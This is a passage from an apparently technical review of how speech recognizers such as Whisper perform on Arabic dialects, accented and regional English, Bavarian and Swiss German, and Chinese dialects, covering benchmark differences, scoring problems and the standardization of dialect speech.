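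The test has no North African, Iraqi, Sudanese or Yemeni speech, so it leaves out most of the dialects on which Whisper did worst in Arab Voices. GigaSpeechBench has about 20 hours each of Algerian, Iraqi, Egyptian, Saudi and Syrian speech. On these five dialects, *GigaSpeech 3* reports an average WER of 28.6% for the best general system, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, and 23.9% for models that the project trained separately for each dialect. On Algerian, the best outside system had a WER of about 44%. On a new set of Levantine recordings, *SHAMS* (2026) reports 27.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the lowest of nine systems.

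### The same model on five test sets

This table gives Whisper large-v3's WER, in percent, on each test that includes a dialect. ALMIEYAR's figures for most dialects are whole numbers.

| Dialect | Casablanca | Arab Voices | Bulbul | ALMIEYAR | EchoNova's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 83.1 | 120.4 | 71.7 | 71 | – |
| Algerian | 84.1 | 116.9 | 80.5 | 58 | – |
| Tunisian | – | 111.9 | 48.4 | 45 | – |
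| Egyptian | 49.0 | 35.7 | 61.6 | 56.8 | 28.1 |
| Iraqi | – | 119.9 | – | 39 | – |
| Syrian | – | 14.3 | 58.9 | 54 | 39.6 |
| Jordanian | 39.7 | 41.3 | 34.9 | 46 | – |
| Palestinian | 50.2 | 53.8 | 29.6 | 58 | – |

ALMIEYAR mainly reports results for groups of dialects. Large-v3's WER is 50.0% on the benchmark's Maghrebi (North African) group, which includes Libyan, Tunisian and Algerian as well as Moroccan. Large-v3 did worse on Moroccan than on the other three, with a WER of 71%. Arab Voices reports 120.4% for Moroccan, which is 49 points higher, so the grouping explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

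Runaway output, meaning words the speakers never said, probably accounts for most of the 49-point difference. At a WER of 120.4%, large-v3 must have added at least 20 words for every 100 that the Moroccan speakers said. If it recognized the same share of words as in ALMIEYAR, the added words would explain almost the whole difference.

A few clips in which a system repeats a phrase many times can be enough to raise its WER noticeably. When a system repeated a phrase more than ten times in a row, Khaled and colleagues kept only ten copies. This reduced Whisper's WER on their 120 hours from 28.9% to 26.6%, and Gemini's from 20.0% to 16.1%. In a one-hour test set, a handful of such clips would raise WER far more. On the Yemeni speech from Sanaa in Arab Voices, large-v3 had a WER of 59% and a CER of 1,071%. This suggests that the model wrote some very long strings without spaces, each of which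 counts as a single wrong word.

Added words also help to explain why Egyptian is large-v3's second-best dialect in Arab Voices but its worst group in ALMIEYAR. ALMIEYAR's paper gives both the WER and the match error rate (MER), which includes added words in the denominator. Dividing one by the other gives the number of added words, I, relative to the number of words in the reference, N:

WER / MER = 1 + I / N

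For Egyptian this is 56.8 / 48.9 = 1.16, or about 16 added words for every 100 in the reference. The other five groups have 7 or 8 added words per 100. With 8 instead of 16, the Egyptian WER would be about 49%, in the middle of the range for the other groups. Voxtral and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual Meta model, also added more words on Egyptian than on any other group, while the wav2vec 2.0 models, which have no decoder, added almost none. Something in the Egyptian recordings, perhaps long pauses or noise, may have caused the decoders to keep producing words.

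Large-v3's WER on Iraqi Arabic is 119.9% in Arab Voices, which is nearly all telephone calls, and 39% in ALMIEYAR, where speakers describe pictures. Telephone lines remove the higher frequencies, and friends on the phone interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished. People describing a picture probably speak more carefully, and may use more formal words when explaining what it means.

The actors in *Casablanca* also speak Moroccan Arabic twice as fast as the readers in *Bulbul*, at 3.2 words per second compared with 1.6. Topic matters too. The Palestinian sentences in *Bulbul* are all about the economy and repeat many words, which may be why large-v3's WER on them is only 29.6%.

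Large-v3 may also have been trained on some of the Egyptian clips in Arab Voices, since most come from YouTube videos that were online for years before OpenAI trained the model. Its training data can't have included the clips in ALMIEYAR.

ALMIEYAR appears to have roughly one speaker per dialect. It has about 50 minutes of speech for each, and Ghahroodi and colleagues write that each participant recorded about 50 minutes. They don't give the number of speakers, and some dialects may have had more. The Egyptian result could therefore largely reflect how one Egyptian talks. *Bulbul* has 16 Egyptians in its test set but only three Moroccans, who together read for 20 minutes.

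An hour of speech is too little to measure a model's error rate reliably, even when it comes from a good mixture of sources. Sullivan and colleagues also tested the models on a development set, whose Egyptian part has nearly the same mixture of sources as the test set. Large-v3 had a WER of 35.7% on one and 52.9% on the other. The Omnilingual language model's WER changed in the opposite direction, from 34.8% to 28.8%.

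**Text normalization.** Differences in scoring can't explain much of the gap between Arab Voices and ALMIEYAR, because both teams removed vowel marks and merged the same interchangeable letters. *Bulbul* merges fewer of them, which probably raises its error rates somewhat. In tests on Sudanese Arabic, *What Is in a WER?* (Hamed, 2026) found that merging such spellings lowered the WER of models without dialect training by 4.9 to 7.1 points. A change of that size could reverse the order of two dialects with similar scores, but it is too small to explain the difference between 71% and 120%.

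Results can also differ on the same dataset. The *Casablanca* paper gives large-v3 an average WER of 63.0%, while a later study that Khaled and colleagues quote gives 71.8%. *GigaSpeech 3* therefore reports results from incompatible protocols separately and doesn't use them to rank systems.

### What a dialect's score says about the dialect

A dialect's error rate measures how one model did on particular recordings, scored against particular transcripts. It is weak evidence about the dialect itself unless the result recurs in speech collected differently.

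Moroccan is among large-v3's three worst dialects in all four benchmarks, whether the recordings feature actors, people in YouTube videos, volunteers reading sentences or someone describing a picture. This is good evidence that large-v3 transcribes Moroccan badly, although its error rate depends heavily on the recordings, ranging from 71% to 120%.

The results for Egyptian and Syrian don't agree in this way. Large-v3 did much better on Syrian than on Egyptian in Arab Voices, slightly better in *Bulbul* and ALMIEYAR, and worse in EchoNova's test. These results don't show that either dialect is harder. Ghahroodi and colleagues write that ALMIEYAR isn't meant to rank dialects by difficulty.

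Even a consistently poor score on a dialect may reflect too little training rather than a dialect that is inherently harder to transcribe. In *GigaSpeech 3*, which has separate dialect models, the Algerian model trained on 11,461 hours and had a WER of 33.6%, while the Saudi model trained on 4,512 hours and had a WER of 12.1%, so training hours can't be the whole explanation. Algerians mix a lot of French into their speech and their dialect has no fixed spelling, which may raise any recognizer's WER. But the Algerian test recordings may also be noisier than the Saudi ones. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record a dozen or more people from each country doing the same task with the same equipment.

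## Accented and regional English

Whisper's original training data has almost 600 times as much transcribed speech in English as in Arabic, but Whisper still transcribes some kinds of English poorly. A shortage of data in the language therefore can't be the only reason that recognizers do badly on dialects. The causes are easier to find in English than in Arabic, because English has a standard spelling and linguists have described its accents in great detail.

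### Which speakers get worse transcripts

Graham and Roll (2024), in *Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*, compared Whisper's error rates on native and non-native accents. Whisper did about equally well on American and Canadian speakers, and better on Americans than on British and Australian speakers. Error rates were lower overall for native speakers than for non-native speakers, and also varied with the speaker's sex, the type of language they grew up speaking and their proficiency in English. Whisper did better on read speech than on conversation.

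Whisper may do better on American accents because most of its English training data is American, but without a breakdown of that data by accent, this is a guess.

*The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (Sanabria et al., 2023) describes EdAcc, a set of about 40 hours of video calls between pairs of people, who describe their own accents in more than 40 ways. It also reports tests of Whisper and a commercial recognizer on these calls. Both did reasonably well on American, southern British, South African and Irish speakers, but their word error rates exceeded 20–30% on accents such as Jamaican and Nigerian. The Jamaican result doesn't fit a simple division between native and non-native speakers, since Jamaicans grow up speaking English or a creole that takes most of its words from English.

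A foreign accent alone can have very little effect on accuracy. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 4.1% on the foreign-accented English in Tay and colleagues' WildASR benchmark. The EdAcc results come from an older Whisper model tested on unscripted conversation with different accents, and any of these factors could account for the difference in WER.

In 2025, Jahan and colleagues tested 20 recognizers on four English datasets and found that error rates varied with speakers' birthplace, native language and occupation. There was a notable gap between African American English and mainstream American English. Gender and age made little consistent difference.

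### Smaller models and African accents

Many people run a distilled version of Whisper, a smaller model trained to imitate the output of a larger one. *How biased is Whisper* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ranks 16 full and distilled models on three English tests: the Open ASR Leaderboard, which combines standard test sets; EdAcc; and part of AfriSpeech, a collection of African-accented English on medical and general subjects. The AfriSpeech portion contains 20 apparently Nigerian accents, such as Bini and Gbagyi, that are absent from the collection's training data.

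The table gives the rank of nine of the models, where 1 is the most accurate. The models with "distil" or ".en" in their names handle only English.

| Model | Open ASR Leaderboard | EdAcc | AfriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| large-v3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| distil-large-v3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| large-v3-turbo | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| large-v2 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| distil-large-v2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| medium | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| medium.en | 8 | 6 | 6 |
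| small.en | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| small | 12 | 12 | 9 |

Distil-large-v3 ranks second on the standard test sets but seventh on the Nigerian accents, behind the medium model, so the standard ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model for an app in Lagos. *How biased is Whisper* does not establish whether distillation or English-only training causes the drop.

The turbo model, which was trained on many languages, comes second on AfriSpeech even though its decoder is also far smaller than that of large-v3. OpenAI released four other sizes in both English-only and multilingual versions. At every one of these sizes, the English-only version ranks higher on EdAcc and the multilingual version ranks higher on AfriSpeech. Training on other languages may therefore help a model with the English of people who speak those languages, or related ones. Most of these differences are only one place in the ranking,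 though, and a rank doesn't show how many more errors a model made.

### How "feast" becomes "faced"

Accents differ in regular ways, so they cause regular errors. In much of the American South, including southern Appalachia, several vowels have moved together in what linguists call the Southern Vowel Shift. Michael Montgomery, who compiled a dictionary of Smoky Mountain English, gives the examples of "fist" sounding like "feest" and "feast" sounding like "faced".

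The mouth and throat amplify some frequencies more than others, and listeners tell vowels apart largely by the frequencies of these resonances. In an average man's voice, the lowest resonance is at roughly 300 hertz for the "ee" of "feast" and nearer 500 hertz at the start of the "ay" of "faced". A speaker with the shift starts the vowel of "feast" with the tongue lower, which raises that resonance towards 500 hertz, and then glides up to "ee". The consonants stay the same, so the spectrogram of this "feast" looks much like that of other Americans' "faced", and a recognizer trained mostly on other Americans will give "faced" a high probability.

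Context can correct some of the errors that Southern vowels cause. If a speaker's "feast" sounds like "faced", a decoder with a good knowledge of English will probably still write "they held a feast", because "they held a faced" is ungrammatical. But if a speaker says "the seal is torn" and the recognizer writes "the sail is torn", nothing in the sentence shows the error. Southern listeners don't make this mistake, because the speaker's "sail" has shifted too and sounds closer to "sile". A model could in principle also avoid it by working out the speaker's vowel system from the surrounding speech.

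In *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025) measured how much of the error on Southern speech comes from the Southern Vowel Shift. They recorded people from eastern Tennessee and a comparison group from central Pennsylvania reading a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a short text that phoneticians often use. The recognizer made more errors on the Tennesseans' vowels, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors on the Southern recordings to the shift.

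The recognizer was DARLA, a Dartmouth College tool for linguistic research that uses statistical methods older than Whisper's kind of neural network. *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), an earlier comparison of Appalachian speakers, reported that DARLA had a WER of 59.5% on Southern speech and 47.2% on Midland speech. Because DARLA gets almost half the words wrong even on Midland speech, it is a poor guide to Whisper's error rates. The 50.2% shows that a vowel shift can cause a large share of a recognizer's errors, but a model that makes better use of context may well correct many of them.

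The 2022 paper also tested whether speech rhythm predicted the error rate. Two measures of how vowels and consonants alternate in time did not do so reliably. Speakers whose vowels were more distinct from one another had fewer recognition errors, especially in the Midland group.

### Sorting 3,005 errors on Newcastle English

Newcastle, in north-east England, has its own vocabulary and an accent that most British people recognize. *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* (Serditova and Tang, 2026) uses recordings of unscripted speech from 83 local people. Serditova and Tang chose the commercial recognizer Rev AI because it did best in an earlier trial, with an average WER of 31.95%. CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, did consistently worse, and they dropped the systems from Google and Deepgram because their error rates were so high.

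Two trained phoneticians listened to the recordings and assigned each error that they could link to the dialect to a cause.

| Cause | Errors | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | 1,826 | 60.8 | "bikes" became "backs" |
| Vocabulary and place names | 590 | 19.6 | errors on "aye" ("yes") |
| Dialect form replaced by the standard one | 294 | 9.8 | "me life" became "my life" |
| Grammar | 235 | 7.8 | "me own" became "New Orleans" |
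| Missing plural -s | 39 | 1.3 | "flats" became "flat" |
| Spelling | 21 | 0.7 | "maths" became "math" |

Vowels caused more than 60% of the pronunciation errors. The vowel in "like" and "mind" was the worst, because Newcastle speakers pronounce it in several ways. "Like" came out as "lake", "mind" as "mean" and "wife's" as "was". Rev AI transcribed "say" as "see" 36 times and "see" as "say" 17 times, so a rule that swapped one vowel for the other would not have solved the problem. Another 414 errors came from consonants that Newcastle speakers pronounce partly or wholly in the throat, mostly *t*. "Saturday" became "Sunday" and "convicts" became "comics".

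Rev AI got "aye" wrong roughly 200 times, which accounts for about a third of the vocabulary errors. The word sounds the same as "I", and a system trained on few examples of it meaning "yes" is unlikely to transcribe it correctly. Place names such as Sunderland and Gateshead caused another 13%, though they aren't really dialect words, since a Londoner would use them too.

The line between vocabulary and grammar is also a matter of judgement. Serditova and Tang count errors on *gan* ("go") and *wor* ("our") as grammatical, but both could equally count as local vocabulary. Combining the two categories avoids the problem and gives 825 errors (27%), still less than half as many as pronunciation caused.

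A dialect word is more likely to cause an error than a local vowel, but local vowels are far more common. Every word a Newcastle speaker says has a Newcastle pronunciation, while most of the words themselves are ordinary English. Rev AI consistently got *gan* wrong, writing "gun", "gone" or "can". A closer study of 12 of the speakers suggests that it got most local vowels right. Serditova and Tang measured 1,857 examples of the vowels in "face" and "goat", an average of about 155 per speaker, and no speaker had more than 15 errors on them.

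The same measurements link the errors to how speakers pronounce the vowels. In southern British English, both vowels glide from one position to another, while in traditional Newcastle speech they stay in one position or drift towards the centre of the mouth. An older woman with clear southern-style glides had one error on these vowels. The two speakers with the most errors, from another recording, had short glides or glides towards the centre. Serditova and Tang show only a few chosen speakers, so these examples illustrate the link but do not measure its strength.

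The percentages cover only errors that the coders could confidently link to the dialect, leaving out those from noise and overlapping talk, so 60.8% is pronunciation's share of the dialect errors, not of all errors. The coders also had no comparison group. The recognizer transcribed "I can remember" as "I remember" several times, which they attribute to the way Newcastle speakers pronounce *k*, but a recognizer could easily drop "can" from a Londoner's sentence as well. Lai and colleagues used Pennsylvanian readers as a comparison group.

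Men's speech accounted for 57.4% of the errors. Serditova and Tang suggest that men use more local forms. The only clear gender difference they found was in vocabulary, which fits this explanation. But their statistical model predicts the number of errors per speaker without adjusting for how much each person said, so the men may have had more errors partly because they talked more.

### Standard words in an unfamiliar accent

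Research on African American English also separates the effects of pronunciation and wording. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues ran several leading recognizers on interviews with Black and White Americans, and the WER was almost twice as high for the Black speakers. They then compared identical phrases said by people in both groups. The recognizers still made more errors on the Black speakers, so differences in words and grammar can't explain the whole gap.

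Grammar also affects recognition accuracy. African American English uses "be" for things that happen regularly, so "she be working" means she usually works. Martin and Tang found in 2020 that recognizers made more errors on this "be" and the words around it than on other uses of "be".

In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) examined the loss of a consonant at the end of a word, as when "test" sounds like "tess", and the use of "-in'" for "-ing". Each feature raised the error rate by a small but statistically significant amount. Many White Americans also use both in casual speech, which may be why recognizers handle them fairly well.

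Adding a separate language model to the recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, cut errors on the words under study from 12,734 to 8,283, or by 35%. Errors in which the recognizer output a word that differed from the correct one by a single sound fell from 1,006 to 277.

This result complicates the suspicion that a model with strong knowledge of written English will do badly on dialect. When someone says a standard word in an unfamiliar accent, this knowledge helps the model find the word. When someone says the dialect word *gan*, it makes the model more likely to write "gone". A stronger decoder should therefore narrow the gap for accents more than for dialects. Talafha and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since Whisper made far fewer errors when Egyptians read standard Arabic than when Egyptians spoke their dialect.

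### What else differs between groups of speakers

A higher error rate for Nigerians than for Americans may have little to do with accent if the two groups were recorded differently. *MD3* (2023) presents conversations from the United States, India and Nigeria, and reports that Whisper's accuracy differed among the three countries. It names two possible causes, Whisper's sensitivity to dialect and differences in audio quality, but the recordings can't separate their effects. Whether speech is conversational or read can matter even more. In Tay and colleagues' tests, English conversation had nearly five times the error rate of read speech.

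Error rates also depend on what people talk about. *PAREDA* (2026) contains discussions of language-technology research by speakers with several accents. Whisper's smallest model got an average of 45.8% of the technical terms wrong, but only 7.6% of grammatical words such as "the" and "of". The 45.8% average gives rare terms the same weight as common ones. Counting every occurrence equally, the model got 35 of 117 technical terms wrong (30%), still several times the rate for grammatical words. If the Indian speakers in a test discussed machine translation and the Americans discussed their holidays, the Indian speakers would have a higher error rate even if accent made no difference.

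Accent is hard to separate from proficiency in non-native speakers. Someone who has spoken English for a year hesitates more, restarts sentences and chooses unexpected words, all of which make recognition harder. If the Vietnamese speakers in a dataset are new students and the Dutch speakers are university lecturers, a difference in recognition accuracy between the two groups is weak evidence about the effect of their accents.

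Human transcripts can add to a model's error count. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), a study of Whisper models fine-tuned on British regional speech, reports that a significant portion of the manually checked errors were differences in transcription style. The models and the transcribers treated dates, times and words like "um" differently, and the score counted these differences as mistakes.

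### Recordings of the same text

Asking everyone to read the same text removes several of these problems. No group has harder vocabulary, longer sentences or more dialect grammar, and the spelling in the reference transcript is the same for everyone. If Tennesseans and Pennsylvanians both read "Goldilocks" and the Tennesseans have a higher error rate, the cause must be how they read it or how they were recorded.

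People reading the same text aloud differ in speed, fluency and microphones as well as accent. *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties* addresses some of these differences by using recordings of the same words by speakers of different British varieties, and by considering speech rate and each speaker's use of accent features alongside the variety itself. If a reader skips a word and the scorer uses the printed text as the reference, a correct transcript counts as an error, so researchers need to check what each person said.

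Same-text tests probably understate the trouble people have in everyday use. Most people speak closer to standard English when they read aloud, and a Newcastle speaker reading from a printed text has no occasion to say *gan* or *wor*. The tests isolate pronunciation by leaving out the rest of the dialect. Koenecke and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing identical phrases from unscripted interviews, but only short phrases recur word for word in conversation.

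Researchers can also vary how easy a word is to guess from its sentence. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compares Whisper with 75 human transcribers on recordings of 300 English sentences by 20 speakers, half with American accents and half with Spanish ones. Each sentence ended in one of 100 target words, which was easy to guess in some sentences, as in "The farmer milked the cows", and hard in others. Accent affected Whisper and the humans to a similar degree, but they used sentence context differently.

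Doing worse on Spanish-accented speech is therefore not necessarily unique to speech recognizers, though listeners who know the accent well might have done better than these transcribers.

### Marking down the speaker

Accent can also affect AI models that judge speech directly, for example by scoring a job interview or a spoken test. In November 2026, University of Washington researchers reported that models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script (Schlosser, 2026, *Accent bias*, on the technology news site GeekWire).

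The words were identical, so the speakers' answers could not have differed in content. A model could transcribe every word of a Nigerian applicant's answer correctly and still score it lower, because the sound of the voice reaches the part of the model that does the scoring. Measuring WER would not reveal this bias.

Whether a lower score is unfair depends partly on what the test is for. Examiners in an English speaking test normally mark pronunciation, so some difference in scores between people reading the same script may be legitimate, though a speaker who is easy to understand shouldn't lose marks merely for having a Nigerian accent. That justification doesn't apply to an interview for an accounting job. An employer could have a model score only a transcript of the answers, which would remove the accent from the scoring, but the applicant would then depend on the transcript being accurate.

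## When dialect speech is written out in the standard language

Serditova and Tang counted an error when the recognizer Rev AI transcribed a Newcastle speaker's "me life" as "my life", although many people would want "my life" in a transcript. Writing dialect speech as its standard-language equivalent is called standardization. It matters more for dialects that are further from their standard than Newcastle English is, because a recognizer that standardizes them well may change more than half of the words.

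*A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) compares a dialect sentence from a German children's story with a Standard German version and with Whisper large-v3's output. In the sentence, read aloud in a dialect of Middle Franconia in northern Bavaria, the speaker orders everyone to spread out and look for Mathilda's coin, and threatens to show them what's what if they don't. The comparison shows how standardization differs from transcription, translation and plain error.

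| English | Dialect, as spoken | Standard German version | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| you (plural) | eich | euch | euch |
| Mathilda's coin | da Mathilda ihr Geldstück | Mathildas Geldstück | der Mathilda ihr Geldstück |
| what's what | wo da Bartl an Most hoid | wo es langgeht | wo der Badl den Most holt |
| spread out | ausschwärma | ausschwärmen | Ausschwärmer |

A transcription of the dialect would keep *eich*, but Whisper standardized it to *euch*. In the phrase for "Mathilda's coin", it standardized the spelling but kept the dialect's grammar (literally "the Mathilda her coin"), a construction also acceptable in informal German.

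The dialect idiom for "what's what" literally means "where Barthel fetches the cider". The Standard German version replaces it with another idiom, "where it runs along", which shares almost no words with the original, so this is translation. The boundary between standardization and translation is not sharp, and many researchers call all standardization translation because it turns one variety into a closely related one. Whisper's output kept the word for cider but replaced the name Barthel with *Badl*, which is meaningless.

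*Ausschwärmer* is a noun meaning roughly "swarmers", but the sentence needs a verb. The error looks like ordinary German, so standard spelling alone doesn't show that a recognizer understood the dialect.

### Two references for each recording

Scoring against a single reference transcript doesn't distinguish standardization from error, so Blaschke and colleagues made two references for each dialect recording, one in dialect and one in Standard German.

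The recordings are stories for young children from the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. Nineteen professional speakers read four hours of them in their native dialects. These dialects cover all seven administrative regions of Bavaria and belong to three groups (Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic). Another half hour is in Standard German, for comparison. The stories differ between dialects but share a genre and style.

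None of these dialects has a widely used spelling, so the transcriber wrote the words roughly as they sound. The same person, who speaks Standard German and an Upper Bavarian dialect, wrote both references. A Franconian might have spelled the Franconian stories differently.

On average, the dialect and Standard German references for a sentence differ in 57% of their words and 24% of their characters. A perfect Standard German transcript would therefore have a word error rate of about 57% if scored against the dialect reference.

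Blaschke and colleagues also report BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. It checks how many of the output's single words and sequences of two, three and four words also occur in the reference:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B lowers the score when the output is shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise. BLEU penalizes reordered phrases less than WER does, but it still penalizes a good synonym.

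| Recordings, scored against Standard German | WER (%) | CER (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard German | 9 | 3 | 88 |
| Dialect | 31 | 16 | 56 |

These results are from Whisper large-v3, which did best of the 14 models tested. The others included smaller Whisper models, versions with extra German training, and Meta's XLS-R and MMS. Large-v3-turbo was only slightly worse, despite its much smaller decoder. Trained speakers reading to small children are probably among the easiest dialect speakers to follow, so an error rate more than three times that for standard speech is a large gap.

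### Why Whisper's output leans towards the standard

Whisper's output for the dialect recordings was nearly always closer to the Standard German reference than to the dialect one. The larger models wrote fairly standard German, so their error rates against the dialect reference could not fall much below the distance between the two references.

Unlike Whisper, XLS-R and MMS, which have no decoder, produced output closer to the dialect reference than to the Standard German one. The larger XLS-R model had a CER of 26% against the dialect and 33% against Standard German, even though it had learned to transcribe only from Standard German recordings. Blaschke and colleagues link the difference to Whisper's decoder, which acts as a language model. This is plausible, but the models were also trained differently, and Whisper's training data may have included dialect speech with standard-language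 captions. The dialect reference also suits models that write letter by letter, because the transcriber spelled by sound.

None of this makes XLS-R a good dialect transcriber. Large-v3 still had the lowest error rates against the dialect reference as well.

The team compared large-v3's output with the references word by word, using one story per region, to see how well it standardized the dialect speech. The table shows some differences between the two references and how Whisper transcribed those words.

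| Difference between the references | Share of words (%) | Matched Standard German (%) | Valid alternative (%) | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| Pronunciation or word form | 47 | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Article before a name | 3 | 10 | 77 | 13 |
| Different word or phrase | 2 | 8 | 30 | 63 |
| Word order | 1 | 0 | 82 | 18 |

Whisper standardized pronunciation far more reliably than grammar. It usually kept the dialect's word order and its articles before names, which informal German allows. It mostly failed where the dialect used a different word from standard German.

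But such words are rare. Pronunciation and word form account for roughly nine errors per 100 words (20% of 47), and different words for about one. Pronunciation also caused most of the dialect errors on Newcastle English. In the two largest groups, which cover about 90% of the words, errors outnumber valid alternatives by more than two to one. Most of the 31% WER is therefore misrecognition that a more lenient scorer would not remove.

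Three native German speakers also rated some of large-v3's sentences from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.9 for preserving the meaning and 3.7 for fluency. Their ratings correlated with WER at just under −0.6, so the error rate predicted their ratings only moderately well.

*Are ASR foundation models generalized enough to capture features of regional dialects* (2025) reports how often several recognizers correctly wrote Bengali words specific to each region. Tugstugi, a Whisper model fine-tuned on standard Bengali, did worst in every region. It often wrote nothing for a dialect word, or wrote the standard word that sounded most like it. These replacements aren't standardization, because they lose the meaning. A version with further training on regional speech also did poorly, though its spellings followed the sounds more closely.

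### Swiss German and its Standard German transcripts

People in German-speaking Switzerland speak Swiss German in almost every situation but write Standard German. Swiss viewers expect Standard German subtitles under dialect interviews, and parliaments publish Standard German minutes of dialect debates. Researchers have mostly adopted the same convention. *Spaiche* (2023) switched to Standard German references for the rest of its experiments because Whisper did so badly against dialect transcripts.

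Dolev, Lutz and Aepli (2024), in *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?*, tested large-v3 zero-shot against Standard German references.

| Test set | Speech | WER (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| STT4SG-350 | written sentences that speakers put into dialect | 23.0 | 63.1 |
| SwissDial | the same, limited to close renderings | 23.0 | 61.0 |
| Swiss Parliaments Corpus | speeches in Bern's cantonal parliament | 29.5 | 57.0 |
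| Mock clinical interviews | unscripted conversation | 37.2 | 44.3 |

Some of these errors come from the reference text rather than from Whisper. In one parliamentary clip, the speaker says *und das isch schlächt* ("and that is bad"). Whisper correctly wrote *Und das ist schlecht*, but the minutes used as the reference leave out "and", so the clip has a WER of 33%. Tense causes similar mismatches because Swiss German has one past tense and Standard German has two. A translator must choose between them, and Whisper switched from one to the other within the same passage.

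In SwissDial and STT4SG-350, speakers started from Standard German sentences and said them in their own dialect. For a SwissDial sentence beginning with *derzeit* ("currently"), one speaker said *momentan* instead. If a recognizer correctly writes *momentan*, which is also a Standard German word, it is counted as an error because the reference has *derzeit*. Dolev and colleagues reduced the problem by using the 500 sentences in each dialect that stayed closest to the Standard German.

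A test can also be too easy when its speakers translate written sentences into dialect. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, argues that these speakers keep the Standard German sentence structure, which they would not do in ordinary conversation.

Human raters judged Whisper's output much more favorably than its WER would suggest. Dolev and colleagues asked 28 native speakers of German or Swiss German to compare 119 sentences of Whisper's output from the mock interviews with the reference. The average scores were 4.36 out of 5 for meaning and 4.39 for fluency. The raters were students, colleagues and acquaintances who compared the texts without hearing the speaker, but their scores are still strikingly high given that the WER on the interviews was between 33% and 37%.

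The worst-rated sentences show that WER can also understate how serious an error is. One woman said she usually ate something small in the evening, but the transcript says "huge". In another sentence, the time she got up changed from quarter past six to 4:15. Each mistake changes very few words, and WER counts replacing "small" with "huge" the same as replacing it with a harmless synonym. The interviews were preparation for a study on suicide prevention, where the time a patient woke up might well matter to researchers.

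Akeret tried to measure how much of the error rate comes from valid rewording. On 5,750 test clips from across the Swiss dialects, large-v3 had a WER of 28.6%, and Akeret's fine-tuned version had 25.6%. A program using rules about tense, word order, synonyms and spelling classified 64% of the fine-tuned model's sentences as correct in meaning. These sentences contributed about 11.5 points of the 25.6% WER, and sentences with real mistakes contributed the other 14.

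Those 14 points still include some harmless differences, because when a sentence has one wrong word and two acceptable rewordings, all three count as errors. After checking 60 sentences by hand, Akeret estimated the true error rate at 8.5%. That figure is too precise for such a small check, and the analysis doesn't cover Whisper as released. But the finding that close to half of the measured errors come from sentences with the right meaning fits the ratings that Dolev and colleagues collected.

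A reference transcript can also favour Whisper. D'Intino and Hutter (2025), in *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech*, collected 303 hours of speech from 39 Swiss radio and television stations. Large-v3 drafted every transcript, and people corrected the drafts. Where two wordings were equally good, the correctors had little reason to change the one already there. The zero-shot WER on this test was 37.4% for the small model, 27.2% for medium and about 21% for large-v3, the last inferred from the reported improvement from fine-tuning. Some of large-v3's lead probably comes from having drafted the reference transcripts.

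Whisper's training data may also have included examples of this task. D'Intino and Hutter, among others, found signs of Swiss broadcasts in the data, and these probably came with their usual Standard German subtitles.

### Letting the user choose: Chinese

In 2026, the developers of several Chinese speech recognizers and test sets began to treat transcribing a dialect and translating it into Mandarin as separate tasks. The collection *WenetSpeech-Wu* (2026), for example, tests recognition of Wu, the group of dialects spoken around Shanghai, separately from its translation into Mandarin.

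In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report*, Bian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a speech recognizer from Alibaba on 16 dialects. For seven, including Cantonese and Sichuanese, the model had to transcribe the dialect as spoken. For the other nine, including the dialects of Shanghai and Wenzhou, it had to write the speech out in Mandarin. Its average character error rate (CER) was 9.4%, compared with 16.8% and 20.4% for two Chinese competitors.

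The largest gap was on the Wenzhou dialect, where Alibaba's model had a CER of 14.2% and both competitors had about 65%. A model that wrote Wenzhou words instead of Mandarin would get a very high CER on this test even if it recognized every word, so a high CER alone doesn't show that a model failed to recognize the speech.

For this reason, Bian and colleagues also had a large language model grade each output from 0 to 10. It lowered the grade when the meaning changed, when a recognizer turned dialect into Mandarin despite instructions not to, and when dialect words remained in a Mandarin translation. This is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of failure, though the test recordings, the recognizer and the grader all belonged to Alibaba.

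In the next version, which Alibaba described in October 2026, users can instruct the model either to keep the dialect's wording, for example to document a dialect, or to write Mandarin for readers who don't know the dialect (*Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, 2026). Whisper has no equivalent setting.

Older test sets can be unclear about which task they measure. Alibaba scores KeSpeech as a test of translation into Mandarin, while Tay and colleagues took the clips for their accent test from it. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) has ten hours of speech in each of six Chinese dialects. Its references are phonetic transcriptions for five dialects and Mandarin translations for Min, because Min's written characters match its pronunciation in complicated ways. An average over all six would mix transcription and translation scores.

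### The case for a standard transcript

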